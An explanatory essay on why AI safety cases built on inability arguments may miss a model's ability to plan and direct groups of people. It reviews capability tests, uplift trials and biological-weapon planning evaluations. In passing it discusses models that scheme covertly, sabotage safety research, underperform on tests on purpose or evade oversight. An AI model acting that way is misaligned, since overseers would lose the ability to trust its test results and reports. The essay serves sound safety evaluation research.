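# Strategic planning and the organizing of people as capabilities that AI danger tests rarely measure

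## What does an inability argument claim, and what do its tests measure?

Before release, companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. When a model does badly on these tests, its developer can argue that it is safe because it is too weak to cause such harm, whoever uses it and whatever they ask of it. Researchers call this an inability argument.

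The tests behind an inability argument mostly measure domain skill, meaning technical ability in one field, such as finding flaws in software or knowing laboratory protocols. A large undertaking, harmful or not, also needs someone to plan it, assign roles and keep people working toward one goal. A model could have plenty of this organizing ability and still fail the technical tests. How much this matters depends on exactly what the argument claims and what its tests detect.

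### Safety cases and the robber

An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Car making, health care and high-rise building have since adopted it too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (2025) that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument linking the two. The linking argument is the hard part, because a test score only describes performance on the test, and the argument has to show what that implies about the world outside it.

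In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worked out how a developer might make that link for AI. They illustrate the options with four reasons someone might be confident that a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk yet, which is the inability argument. The robber may be in jail, which corresponds to a "control" argument, in which the system could do harm but restrictions stop it. The robber may be someone who does not steal, which corresponds to an argument from trustworthiness. Finally, the head of the security service may vouch for the diamond's safety, just as people might one day defer to a credible AI adviser on whether another system is safe.

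A developer who can show that a model is incapable of causing a given harm doesn't have to prove anything about safeguards or about what the model would choose to do. But the claim has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where anyone can download the model and nobody monitors its use. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), AISI judged that capability tests were enough to argue that the models of that time could not pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control.

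Comparing an AI model to an infant also makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because an infant lacks every relevant ability, whereas a model's abilities are uneven. It is harder to make an inability argument about a robber who cannot walk but can direct a gang.

### From a feared outcome to a failed test

Clymer and colleagues give the inability argument a standard structure, which starts from an unacceptable outcome. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause that outcome. For each strategy, the team designs a proxy task, a safe test chosen so that failing it shows the model could not do the dangerous thing. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after the testers have tried hard to make it succeed, the developer concludes that it cannot carry out the strategies.

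Three examples show the workflow. In the first, terrorists use AI to develop a biological weapon. The strategy is to ask a chatbot for instructions, and the proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of related questions. In the second, AI systems earn money and copy themselves across the internet until they have gathered destructive power. The proxy task is to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. In the third, an AI system steals a more powerful model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). The proxy task is to spot weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information.

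None of these tasks involves directing people. The Mechanical Turk example comes closest, since the site is a place to hire them, but the test ends once the account exists. It doesn't measure how well the model would brief workers, divide up a job or notice that someone had done it badly. This omission shows which strategies came to mind when researchers first set out the method, but it proves nothing about later practice, because Clymer and colleagues offer the examples only as illustrations.

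A failed task is evidence of inability only if the testers got the model's best performance out of it, which is called elicitation. Clymer and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard, in which testers train the model further on demonstrations of people doing the task. Even then, the model might be able to succeed in a way the demonstrations don't show. The training might go wrong, or the demonstrations might be too few or too alike. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. These problems seem likely to be more serious for organizing people than for answering virology questions, because a demonstration of leading twenty people for three months is expensive to record and another good leader would do it differently.

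The developer must also show that the inability will last, because after release users find better prompts and build scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of a task, modest improvements after release should not make it dangerous.

Planning matters at the final step of the argument, which works only if the red team is about as good at thinking of strategies as real attackers and the AI systems themselves. The authors suggest that developers could evaluate an AI system's planning capabilities to argue that it is unlikely to devise a harmful strategy the red team missed. A poor planner would probably not find a strategy that a team of experts had overlooked, so developers could still rely on the experts' list.

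This suggestion is sensible, but it uses planning tests for a narrow purpose. They would help ensure that the list of strategies is complete, but they would not measure how much a plan from the model would improve the work of a group of people who already have some of the technical skills.

Clymer and colleagues do consider groups when they discuss the risk from many AI systems acting together. They observe that large-scale cooperation produced humanity's most impressive achievements, such as the Apollo missions, and propose measuring how the quality of dangerous research changes as the number of cooperating systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. But these groups consist of AI systems pooling their abilities, not people directed by an AI system.

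### A worked example from cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed early version of the argument. It shows how to get, step by step, from the claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a score on hacking exercises. The argument is laid out as a tree, in which broad claims split into narrower ones until a test result can support each claim at the bottom directly. Most splits need a side-claim, an extra assumption without which the step fails. The paper also records "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false.

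The tree divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which experts understand from experience, and novel ones, which nobody can test for in advance. For novel attacks, the developer has to rely on monitoring after release and promises to revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each of which describes a path to harm by naming who acts, by what means and against what target.

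In the example that Goemans and colleagues work through in full, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, tries to attack critical national infrastructure by finding and exploiting software flaws. "Uplift" means that the model helps this actor perform like someone at a higher level on a fixed scale. The next level is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

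The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or does not. One set tests discovering flaws and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only internet search to help them. The inability argument ultimately depends on results like the model scoring no higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises.

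| Step | Claim | Side-claim it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide up cyber risk | The model adds no unacceptable risk from conventional or novel attacks | The two types cover all attacks, and the developer will notice and respond to novel ones | Harm may outrun monitoring; developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down |
| Choose risk models | The model cannot lift a technical non-expert to a higher rung | The chosen paths include the easiest ones to serious harm | Some attack methods are secret |
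| Choose proxy tasks | The model stays below the threshold on both sets of exercises | Exercises and thresholds reflect usefulness in real attacks | Evaluators may favour tasks the model fails; combined scores may miss how abilities interact |
| Run the tests | The model did not beat the apprentice baseline | Testers elicited its full ability, and it did not underperform on purpose | Attackers may have better training data or unpublished techniques |

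The inability argument relies heavily on the side-claim about the easiest paths. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model which cannot enable the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That follows if dangerous abilities all fall on a single scale from easy to hard. It is less convincing for an ability that doesn't fit on that scale, which might help a lone data analyst only a little but help a team of competent hackers who keep getting in each other's way much more.

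The ladder's lower rungs describe individuals by their years of experience. A rung near the top, the "moderately resourced nation-state", employs many specialists and spends $1–10 million and several months on an operation. It differs from a single expert partly in how it is organized. A model that helped a small group work like a larger organization would arguably provide uplift under the template's own definition, but capture-the-flag exercises would not detect it. The authors themselves ask for a broader account of uplift that includes larger and more frequent attacks as well as more skilled ones.

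Even if an inability argument overlooks no ability, its long chain of claims makes it hard to be confident in the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of the template with seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to roughly 5%. They caution that this result applies to independent claims which must all hold, and that an argument with several separate supports for one claim might do better. Still, a claim such as "these exercises reflect usefulness in real attacks" is a matter of judgement, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of it.

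Neither the template nor AISI, whose researchers helped write it, presents the work as finished. AISI's post *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept that covers only some of the relevant arguments. A full case would also have to address, for example, the developer's safety culture and staff training.

### The kinds of test

Hacking exercises are one of several assessment methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the methods developers use and how they reason from the results.

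Question sets require the fewest resources of these tests. LAB-Bench measures performance on practical biology research tasks, and WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that might interest people with malicious aims. Developers often use such scores for a relative assessment, inferring that a new model is safe if it scores consistently below an older one they already judged safe. This can take only days, but it carries over any gap in the earlier judgement, since developers learn nothing new from biology scores about abilities that nobody examined in the older model.

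Automated tasks require the model to do something, such as solve a capture-the-flag exercise or repair real software. Developers often use them, together with expert red-teaming, for what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. Domain experts identify a barrier that now prevents severe harm, and the developer checks whether the model removes it. For example, if novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill and the model cannot give them that skill, the barrier remains. The Forum allows for technical, knowledge and operational barriers, so a developer could treat managing a group as one, but the Forum's examples are specialist knowledge, evading detection in cyberattacks, and autonomous research.

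The Forum acknowledges in its report that this approach can fail because experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. In the Forum's example, a model that fails a test of inventing new biological threats may still help in "other unevaluated ways". Testing models one at a time can also miss what an attacker might achieve by combining two models with complementary strengths.

An uplift trial tests people using the model instead of the model alone. Researchers give one group of participants access to the model, give a comparison group ordinary resources such as internet search, and compare the results. When the task covers a substantial part of an attack from start to finish, using safe substitutes, the Forum calls the trial a threat simulation. It regards these simulations as the most direct measure of risk widely available, partly because they don't require experts to have identified the right bottleneck.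 But they are expensive, and a negative result may mean only that the trial had too few participants.

The Forum cautions that positive results from rigorous uplift trials need context, because the trials remove obstacles that real attackers would face. A trial specifies the goal, and it may supply the laboratory and the materials. But setting goals and securing resources are also a large part of what an organizer does. If the experimenters have done that work for both groups, the trial cannot show whether the model would have helped with it, a limitation the report does not mention. Whether biological trials leave room for planning depends on their designs.

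### Harm inability in a misaligned model

The dangers discussed so far come mostly from people misusing a model. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a model that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. "Harm inability" is the paper's term for the claim that such a model very likely could not cause an unacceptable outcome, even if nobody tried to prevent it. A developer can make this claim absolutely or only for a particular setting. For example, a very persuasive model might be harmless in a job where it can only sort text into categories.

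Balesni and colleagues name five capabilities that developers were already testing for in 2024: developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, persuasion, cyber offence, autonomy, and AI research and development. They add three that misuse tests tend to leave out:

- sabotage of AI systems, such as planting vulnerabilities in a developer's infrastructure;
- sabotage of AI research, such as leaving bad news out of a safety report;
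- targeted high-stakes persuasion, which means getting a political leader, a company executive or someone with access to weapons to take extreme action.

The list is explicitly non-exhaustive and does not include organizing ability. The closest capability on it is persuasion. An organizer needs some of that, but talking one powerful person into one drastic act differs from keeping a dozen ordinary people on schedule. Autonomy also overlaps with organizing where it covers long projects that a model carries out by itself.

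The paper is more useful for explaining what must be true before any such list can support a conclusion. It describes evaluators as working from a graph of capabilities, which they seldom draw, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. They test these capabilities with tasks and combine the results into a judgement about the capability they fear. The graph must contain every capability that could lead to harm, but Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring this. The tasks must also cover every capability in the graph, or failure on the existing tasks must reliably predict failure on the missing ones.

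That second possibility would justify leaving organizing out of the tests, but only with evidence that models that are bad at hacking and biology are always bad at organizing too. Balesni and colleagues warn that ability or inability at one task often doesn't transfer straightforwardly to related tasks. They add that realistic tasks are especially hard to build when they involve interacting with people, involve large systems, or last a long time. Organizing people usually does all three, so it is likely to be among the last capabilities to get a good test, however important it is.

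### What the newer templates change

Later work has changed the form of these arguments more than the list of abilities behind them. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and assembled a library of reusable claims, arguments and kinds of evidence. They consider the 2024 cyber template a strong worked example with narrow coverage. Their system can also handle frequent model updates and comparisons with an existing human process. One of their sample claims is "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". A developer could replace the X with organizing ability, but the template does not prompt anyone to do this.

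Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object more fundamentally to the 2024 approach of testing a finished model and declaring it safe to deploy because the tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. They want the safety case to begin with a systematic search for hazards and to continue until the system is retired. Such a search would be a good opportunity to notice an ability missing from the tests, but their own case study covers two familiar hazards, weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment.

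The current research agenda draws on much the same list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for assessing knowledge relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. It also reports that some developers can no longer rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, so the simplest form of the inability argument has already failed for those models. METR still relied on the argument in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, accepting that the risk from misalignment was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

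*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the extent to which capability assessments can support decisions about risk as an unresolved question. It singles out complex settings with many agents, where effects emerge "beyond the model level". A group of people working under a model's direction seems to be such a setting, because the model's contribution shows up in the group's results and may not be visible in any single one of the model's answers.

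## Why would skill at organizing people weaken the argument?

A group working under a model's direction can draw on skills that the model lacks. A test may show that the model is bad at virology or hacking, but it doesn't measure what virologists or hackers could do if the model organized them well. How much this matters depends on what organizing adds to a group that already has skilled members, and on whether those people would have succeeded without the model.

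### What organizing ability covers

Organizing ability consists of planning, assigning roles and sustaining the group's effort. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, argue that any organization, even one of two people, has to solve four problems. It must divide its goal into tasks, allocate the tasks to members, reward members so that they do the work, and give them the information they need to do it and coordinate.

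Planning a campaign is mainly task division. The planner works backward from the goal to the steps that would achieve it, and figures out which steps depend on which. Assigning roles is task allocation, which requires knowing what each member can do. Keeping the group working takes rewards and information. Money motivates people, but so do titles, good working conditions and a choice of colleagues. To keep people informed, an organizer can write schedules and standards that let them do their parts with little discussion, or make it easier for them to talk to each other. Puranam and colleagues think a lack of either motivation or information is enough to break up a joint effort. A model that writes excellent plans but can't tell when a member has stopped cooperating therefore has only part of the ability to organize people.

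Organizing people also takes more than persuasion, which is on Balesni and colleagues' list. A very persuasive organizer could still fail by giving people the wrong jobs, such as putting a chemist in charge of the accounts.

Planning one's own work also differs from organizing other people. An AI agent that spends a day alone on a software project can check directly what it has finished. When other people do the work, the planner has to motivate them and rely on their reports, which may be late, mistaken or dishonest. Models that are good at long solo tasks may also be good organizers, but someone would have to test that.

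### Where the inference fails

In its simplest form, an inability argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causing the harm takes certain skills.
2. The model lacks at least one of them.
3. So the model cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 describes what the whole undertaking needs, while premise 2 describes only one participant. A film director who can't operate a camera can still make films, because someone else on the set can operate it. Likewise, if a model directs a group, both premises could be true and the harm could still happen, because someone in the group has the missing skill.

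Under the usual definitions, a developer can't easily set such a case aside on the grounds that the people cause the harm and the model only helps. Clymer and colleagues count AI systems as causing a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without their direct involvement. They include catastrophes that people and AI systems cause together, such as when AI systems collaborate with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction. A model whose direction turned a failing group into a successful one would meet this definition even if it did none of the technical work.

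To repair the argument, the developer needs a stronger premise that covers every group the model could realistically direct. Either the group and the model together still lack a necessary skill, or the model's direction raises the group's chance of causing the harm by less than the developer's limit for an acceptable increase.

Many people find software flaws for a living, so a developer can't assume that no available group has that skill, as might be true of a very rare one. For many cyber risks, the developer would therefore have to show that the model's direction makes little difference. Low scores on technical questions are weak evidence of that, because they help estimate P(G + M) only for groups that would rely on the model for technical answers.

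Google DeepMind argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that if a model is too weak at hacking to cause harm when a skilled human uses it, it probably can't cause harm through its hacking ability when it acts alone. This seems right, but it covers only the model's own hacking ability and assumes the skilled human is in charge. A test in which an expert uses the model wouldn't show what happens when the model coordinates five experts.

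Outside reviewers have found a related weakness in one of Google DeepMind's own safety cases. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Doing so would take both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) and stealth on a par with the best humans, and the model lacked at least one of the two. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team of six looked for severe harms that had required no such stealth. They found that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and that a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. (Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion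 threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is much the better example.)

The reviewers disputed premise 1 by denying that the harm needs the skill. Organizing ability weakens the argument even when premise 1 is true. But one of the reviewers' criticisms applies to both problems: they considered the company's tests thoughtful, yet found that it supported the need for stealth with little more than an analogy to the oversight of human employees. A developer could easily repeat this imbalance by running hundreds of technical tests and only assuming that the model itself needs the skills they measure.

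### Five tasks and five people

An invented example shows how large the effect of organizing could be. Suppose a project has five tasks and succeeds only if every task succeeds. Five people are available, each suited to exactly one task. A task has a 0.9 chance of success if the right person does it and 0.5 if anyone else does.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
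| Everyone has the wrong task | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
| Everyone has the wrong task, but technical help lifts one task to 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5⁴ | 6% |
| Someone hands out the tasks at random | average over the 120 possible assignments | 7% |
| Four people have the right task, and nobody suits the fifth | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | 33% |
| Everyone has the right task | 0.9⁵ | 59% |

An organizer who moves everyone from the wrong task to the right one raises the project's chance of success from about 3% to 59%, while technical help with a single task raises it only to about 6%. Raising one task's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the project's chances by 1.8, and the organizer does this for five tasks while the technical helper does it for one. The example shows that someone who can't do any of the tasks can still make a very large difference. It doesn't prove that organizing is worth more than technical skill,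 because a technical assistant who was equally helpful with all five tasks would also get the group to 59%.

Technical help also makes much more difference to a well-organized group. If four people have the right tasks but nobody suits the fifth task, help with that task raises the chance of success by 26 percentage points, from 33% to 59%. In the disorganized group, the same help adds less than 3 points. A model's technical help could therefore seem almost useless in a trial with disorganized participants but matter a great deal to a well-organized group.

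The example makes several assumptions that favor the organizer. It starts from the worst possible assignment, but real groups usually have some idea of who is good at what. Even random assignment would give the group a 7% chance of success, which reduces the organizer's improvement from nineteenfold to a bit more than eightfold. The example also assumes that the organizer knows who suits which task, that the members do as they are told, that all the necessary people are already in the group, that the tasks succeed or fail independently, and that the group gets only one try at each. With three tries at each task, even the worst assignment would succeed about 51% of the time and the best more than 99%, so organizing matters most when mistakes are hard to undo.

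### What better management did for Indian weaving mills

A team led by the economist Nicholas Bloom tested whether management changes results in practice by running a randomized experiment on large cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. The experiment started in 2008, and the team published its first results in 2013. Invented numbers can't answer this question, and comparing existing firms doesn't settle it, because profitable firms may find it easier to adopt good practices. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment and what the team found when it went back to the firms.

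The study covered 28 plants at 17 family-owned firms, which averaged about 270 employees each. A consulting company spent a month in every plant, assessing how managers ran it and recommending changes. In the treatment plants, the consultants then stayed for four more months to help managers adopt as many as possible of 38 standard practices in areas such as quality control, inventory and human resources. The control plants got the recommendations without the four months of help.

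Many of the problems were mundane. Before the experiment, 93% of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for acting on the records. The plants also used 19% of their workers to check and mend fabric, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials.

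Adoption of the 38 practices rose by 38 percentage points in the treatment plants and by 12 in the control plants. Output in the treatment firms rose 9.4% relative to the control firms, and productivity, which also counts savings on labour and materials, rose 16.6%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant, roughly doubling them.

The control plants also received a diagnosis and recommendations, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of the follow-up. A chatbot that only writes a plan resembles the consultants' first month. An AI organizer would probably be more dangerous if it also checked on progress, found problems and revised the plan, much as the consultants did over the next four months, when most of the benefit appeared.

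Much of the improvement lasted, but it needed upkeep. In 2017, the treatment plants were using 46% of the practices, down from 60% at the end of the original study but up from 25% at the start. The control plants were using 32%. Plants were more likely to drop a practice when the plant manager changed or the directors were busy.

The firms had been operating for 20 years on average and still had much to gain from ordinary advice. According to J-PAL, the most likely reason is that they lacked information, though the evidence for this is speculative. They were often unaware of practices such as daily factory meetings and standardized operating procedures, or did not believe that simple ones, such as measuring defects, would be profitable. Experienced people can evidently lack basic knowledge about how to run an organization, and a language model could supply it cheaply.

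We can't tell from this how much a model would help a harmful project. The advisers were human, the firms were legal businesses with paid staff, and there were only 17 of them. A weaving mill can also keep running after it spoils a piece of cloth. The same improvement in reliability might matter more in a project where every step has to work, because the gains multiply, or less if the people involved can't meet openly or keep records.

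### Would skilled people need the model?

People who have all the necessary skills may be able to organize themselves. If they would have succeeded without the model, P(G) is already high and the model can't raise it much.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out a test that helps to separate the cases. Under this test, by Carter Musheno of CSIS, a capability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". It is significantly dangerous when it lets more actors cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. Whether a capability meets the test depends on the actor. Musheno imagines each actor with a partly built ladder, whose rungs can include personnel, authority, money, materials and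 expertise. AI can add some of the missing rungs, for example by generating plans.

Organizing ability doesn't help a novice with no associates, because there is nobody to organize. A well-run state programme already has experienced managers and would probably gain little, although the Indian mills are a reason not to be too sure of that. The worrying cases are the groups in between, whose members are technically able but duplicate each other's work, miss deadlines or can't agree on who does what. If poor organization is what holds such a group back, a model that fixed it would meet the CSIS test even if it answered no technical questions. It still couldn't supply materials or equipment that nobody in the group can get.

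Some evidence suggests that problems with organization have held dangerous projects back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that the success of biological weapons programmes depended on intangible factors such as program management and the organization of work. The same factors constrained smaller programmes, including South Africa's and that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader relied on recruited experts. The reply that skilled people could carry out such a project without the model is therefore good for some actors, but the developer has to say which ones.

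### Secrecy makes groups hard to manage

A violent group that has to hide is much harder to run than a weaving mill. Political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in the book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* that leaders of such groups have to delegate to members who don't fully share their aims. Supervising these members more closely makes the group easier to detect. According to Marone's (2014) review of the book, greater secrecy leaves leaders with less control over whom members attack and makes the group less efficient with money. How bad these trade-offs are depends partly on how far members' preferences differ from the leaders' and how much pressure the government applies.

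The quarrels are well documented. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, analyzed 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups since 1880. In 57 of them, the writers reported significant problems of this kind between leaders and members, and in 25 they mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. In a captured letter from the late 1990s, al-Qaeda's military commander rebuked a colleague who had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip, booked tickets for 40,000 and kept the rest.

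An AI organizer would have to deal with the same people, and its messages to them could become evidence. Secrecy would surely keep a real group's chance of success well below the 59% in the five-task example. But secrecy also lowers the chances of groups with human leaders, and the inability argument depends on how much difference the model makes to a group's chances.

Leaders of these groups also seem to value organization enough to keep records that put them at serious risk. In 1986, French police seized a large cache of documents from the Basque separatist group ETA, which they and Spanish police used in damaging raids. When French police captured one of ETA's top leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the group's structure. Shapiro and Siegel attribute such behaviour to the need for institutional memory. A single operation can fail through bad luck, so leaders need a track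 record to judge whether a member is competent, and an unwritten record may be lost when the leader dies or goes to prison.

A group can also improve secrecy and efficiency at the same time. The Provisional IRA reorganized between 1976 and 1979 and became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this partly to "new organizational technology" and thinks such innovations are rare. Marone questions this and asks what the phrase means. It is unclear whether an AI organizer would count as one of these innovations. It might make leaders less dependent on unreliable deputies, but it might also leave a more complete record than any deputy would, and members may not trust it.

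### Good plans need domain knowledge

A planner who knows little about the work is likely to divide it badly. Puranam and colleagues connect good task division with "architectural knowledge", an understanding of the parts of a complex system and how they are related. People gain this knowledge from experience.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar objection to many warnings about AI. Written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can't put into words, and a user without the relevant training can't spot the errors in a model's advice. The Soviet Union ran into the first problem when it sent an anthrax weapon designed at one institute to another site for production. The second site had extensive protocols and samples, but it still took five years to succeed and needed scientists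 from the first institute to work alongside its staff.

This is probably the best of the objections, because it means organizing ability and domain skill aren't fully separable. A model that knew nothing about biology couldn't direct a biological project. But a model can fail an expert-level test and still know a good deal. A manager needs to know enough to divide up the work, choose people and notice when something has gone wrong, and can ask the experts about the rest. How much knowledge that takes would have to be measured, but it may be well below a pass mark based on expert performance.

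Management also played a part in the Soviet example. Bringing the two teams together closed the gaps in knowledge, and an organizer could decide to do that without having the missing knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that teams hold "communal knowledge" that no single member has and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. Covert programmes typically adopt forms of management that hinder learning, because they have to avoid detection. If obstacles like these help keep us safe from biological weapons, a developer who relies on them needs some evidence that a model can't help people overcome them. A model may well be unable to, since much tacit knowledge passes between people only when they work side by side for a long time.

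### Recruits must first be won over

Even an excellent organizer needs people who will follow its directions. Shapiro and Siegel note that few people are willing to become terrorists, even in populations that believe deeply in a cause, and that each attempt to recruit someone brings new security risks.

Organizing people could be the hardest step for a misaligned model acting on its own. It would have to find people with the right skills, give them a reason to help and keep them from reporting it. But an existing group has already recruited its members. Its leader can ask a model for plans and pass on the instructions, and the other members may not know or care where they came from.

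The consultants in India worked in roughly this way. They had no authority to impose changes, and many directors were sceptical at first. Bloom and colleagues report that the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones once those had produced results. A model used as an adviser might gain influence in the same way. So evidence that models are bad at recruiting strangers would be reassuring about models acting alone, but much less so about a group that chooses to take a model's advice.

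## Do biological weapons evaluations test planning?

Some of these evaluations test planning by having people write a plan with a model's help, which experts then grade. No one tries to carry out the plans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now cites its models' poor strategic judgement as a reason to think that they can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon.

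### RAND's attack plans

An early example came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which small groups of researchers played violent non-state actors planning a biological attack. Each group worked from one of four scenarios. Some groups could use only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Each group had seven weeks, and each member could spend at most 80 hours on the exercise.

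Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale, and a high score required both biology that would work and an operation the attackers could carry out. On average, plans from groups with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans from groups without one.

We can infer little from this result about today's models, which are far more capable. The study also had only a handful of groups in each condition, so it could have detected only a large difference. The design is still useful because people worked together for weeks and the operational side of the plan counted toward its score. But the groups organized themselves, with or without a model, and the experts scored the plans, not the teamwork. If a model had helped a group divide up its work, the scores would have reflected this only if the plan improved as a result.

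### Acquisition plans and laboratory protocols

Anthropic ran a shorter trial of this kind for its Claude 4 system card, the safety document published with those models in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and other groups also used a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a rubric, and the control group averaged 25%, compared with 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out a dangerous level of help, and released Opus 4 with stronger protections.

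Acquiring something in several steps is partly logistics, so this trial did test some planning. In a later trial, described in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the document was more technical. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The graders' rubric included 18 possible "critical failures", each a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail.

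| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Mean critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered a mean below 1.8 notable. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures.

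A protocol with two critical failures still can't work as written, so the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 wouldn't help someone who just followed the instructions. But it could help a group that included a virologist, who would have fewer mistakes to find and fix. The numbers are also noisy. Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, perhaps because the samples were small or because participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

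The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, which suggests that the trial mostly measured the model's technical knowledge. A protocol is a plan in the sense that it orders the steps to take at the bench, but it can be excellent without specifying who should take them.

### Plans for a catastrophe

Anthropic's catastrophic scenario trial came closer to testing strategy. Ten biologists with similar backgrounds had Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe, and several outside experts graded each plan. Anthropic would have counted even one plan as notable if it clearly went beyond what earlier models made possible and the graders judged it both substantially improved by the model and credible enough to carry out.

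No plan met that standard. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps, and the graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. This is partly a failure of planning, since a good planner drops a bad project early, but recognizing that the idea is bad takes knowledge of biology. All ten participants had access to the model, so there was no control group, and the graders had to estimate the model's contribution from the text.

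Specialists got further in a separate red-teaming exercise, where more than a dozen experts in fields such as virology and biosecurity worked with the model and could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies capabilities people already have. But it also accepts that experts can find credible paths to catastrophe without the model, so the quality of their scenarios doesn't measure how much the model added.

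The experts rated that contribution separately, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide.

This scale mostly ranks a model by the source of technical advice it resembles, from a textbook to a junior specialist to a world-leading expert. It has no obvious place for a model that is mediocre at biology but excellent at managing projects. An expert might give such a model a 2 for saving time, even if it could get five quarrelling specialists to work together productively.

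### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known weapons. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having this capability and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low. The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, and is therefore the only one for which Anthropic can still argue that the risk is low because the models lack the capability.

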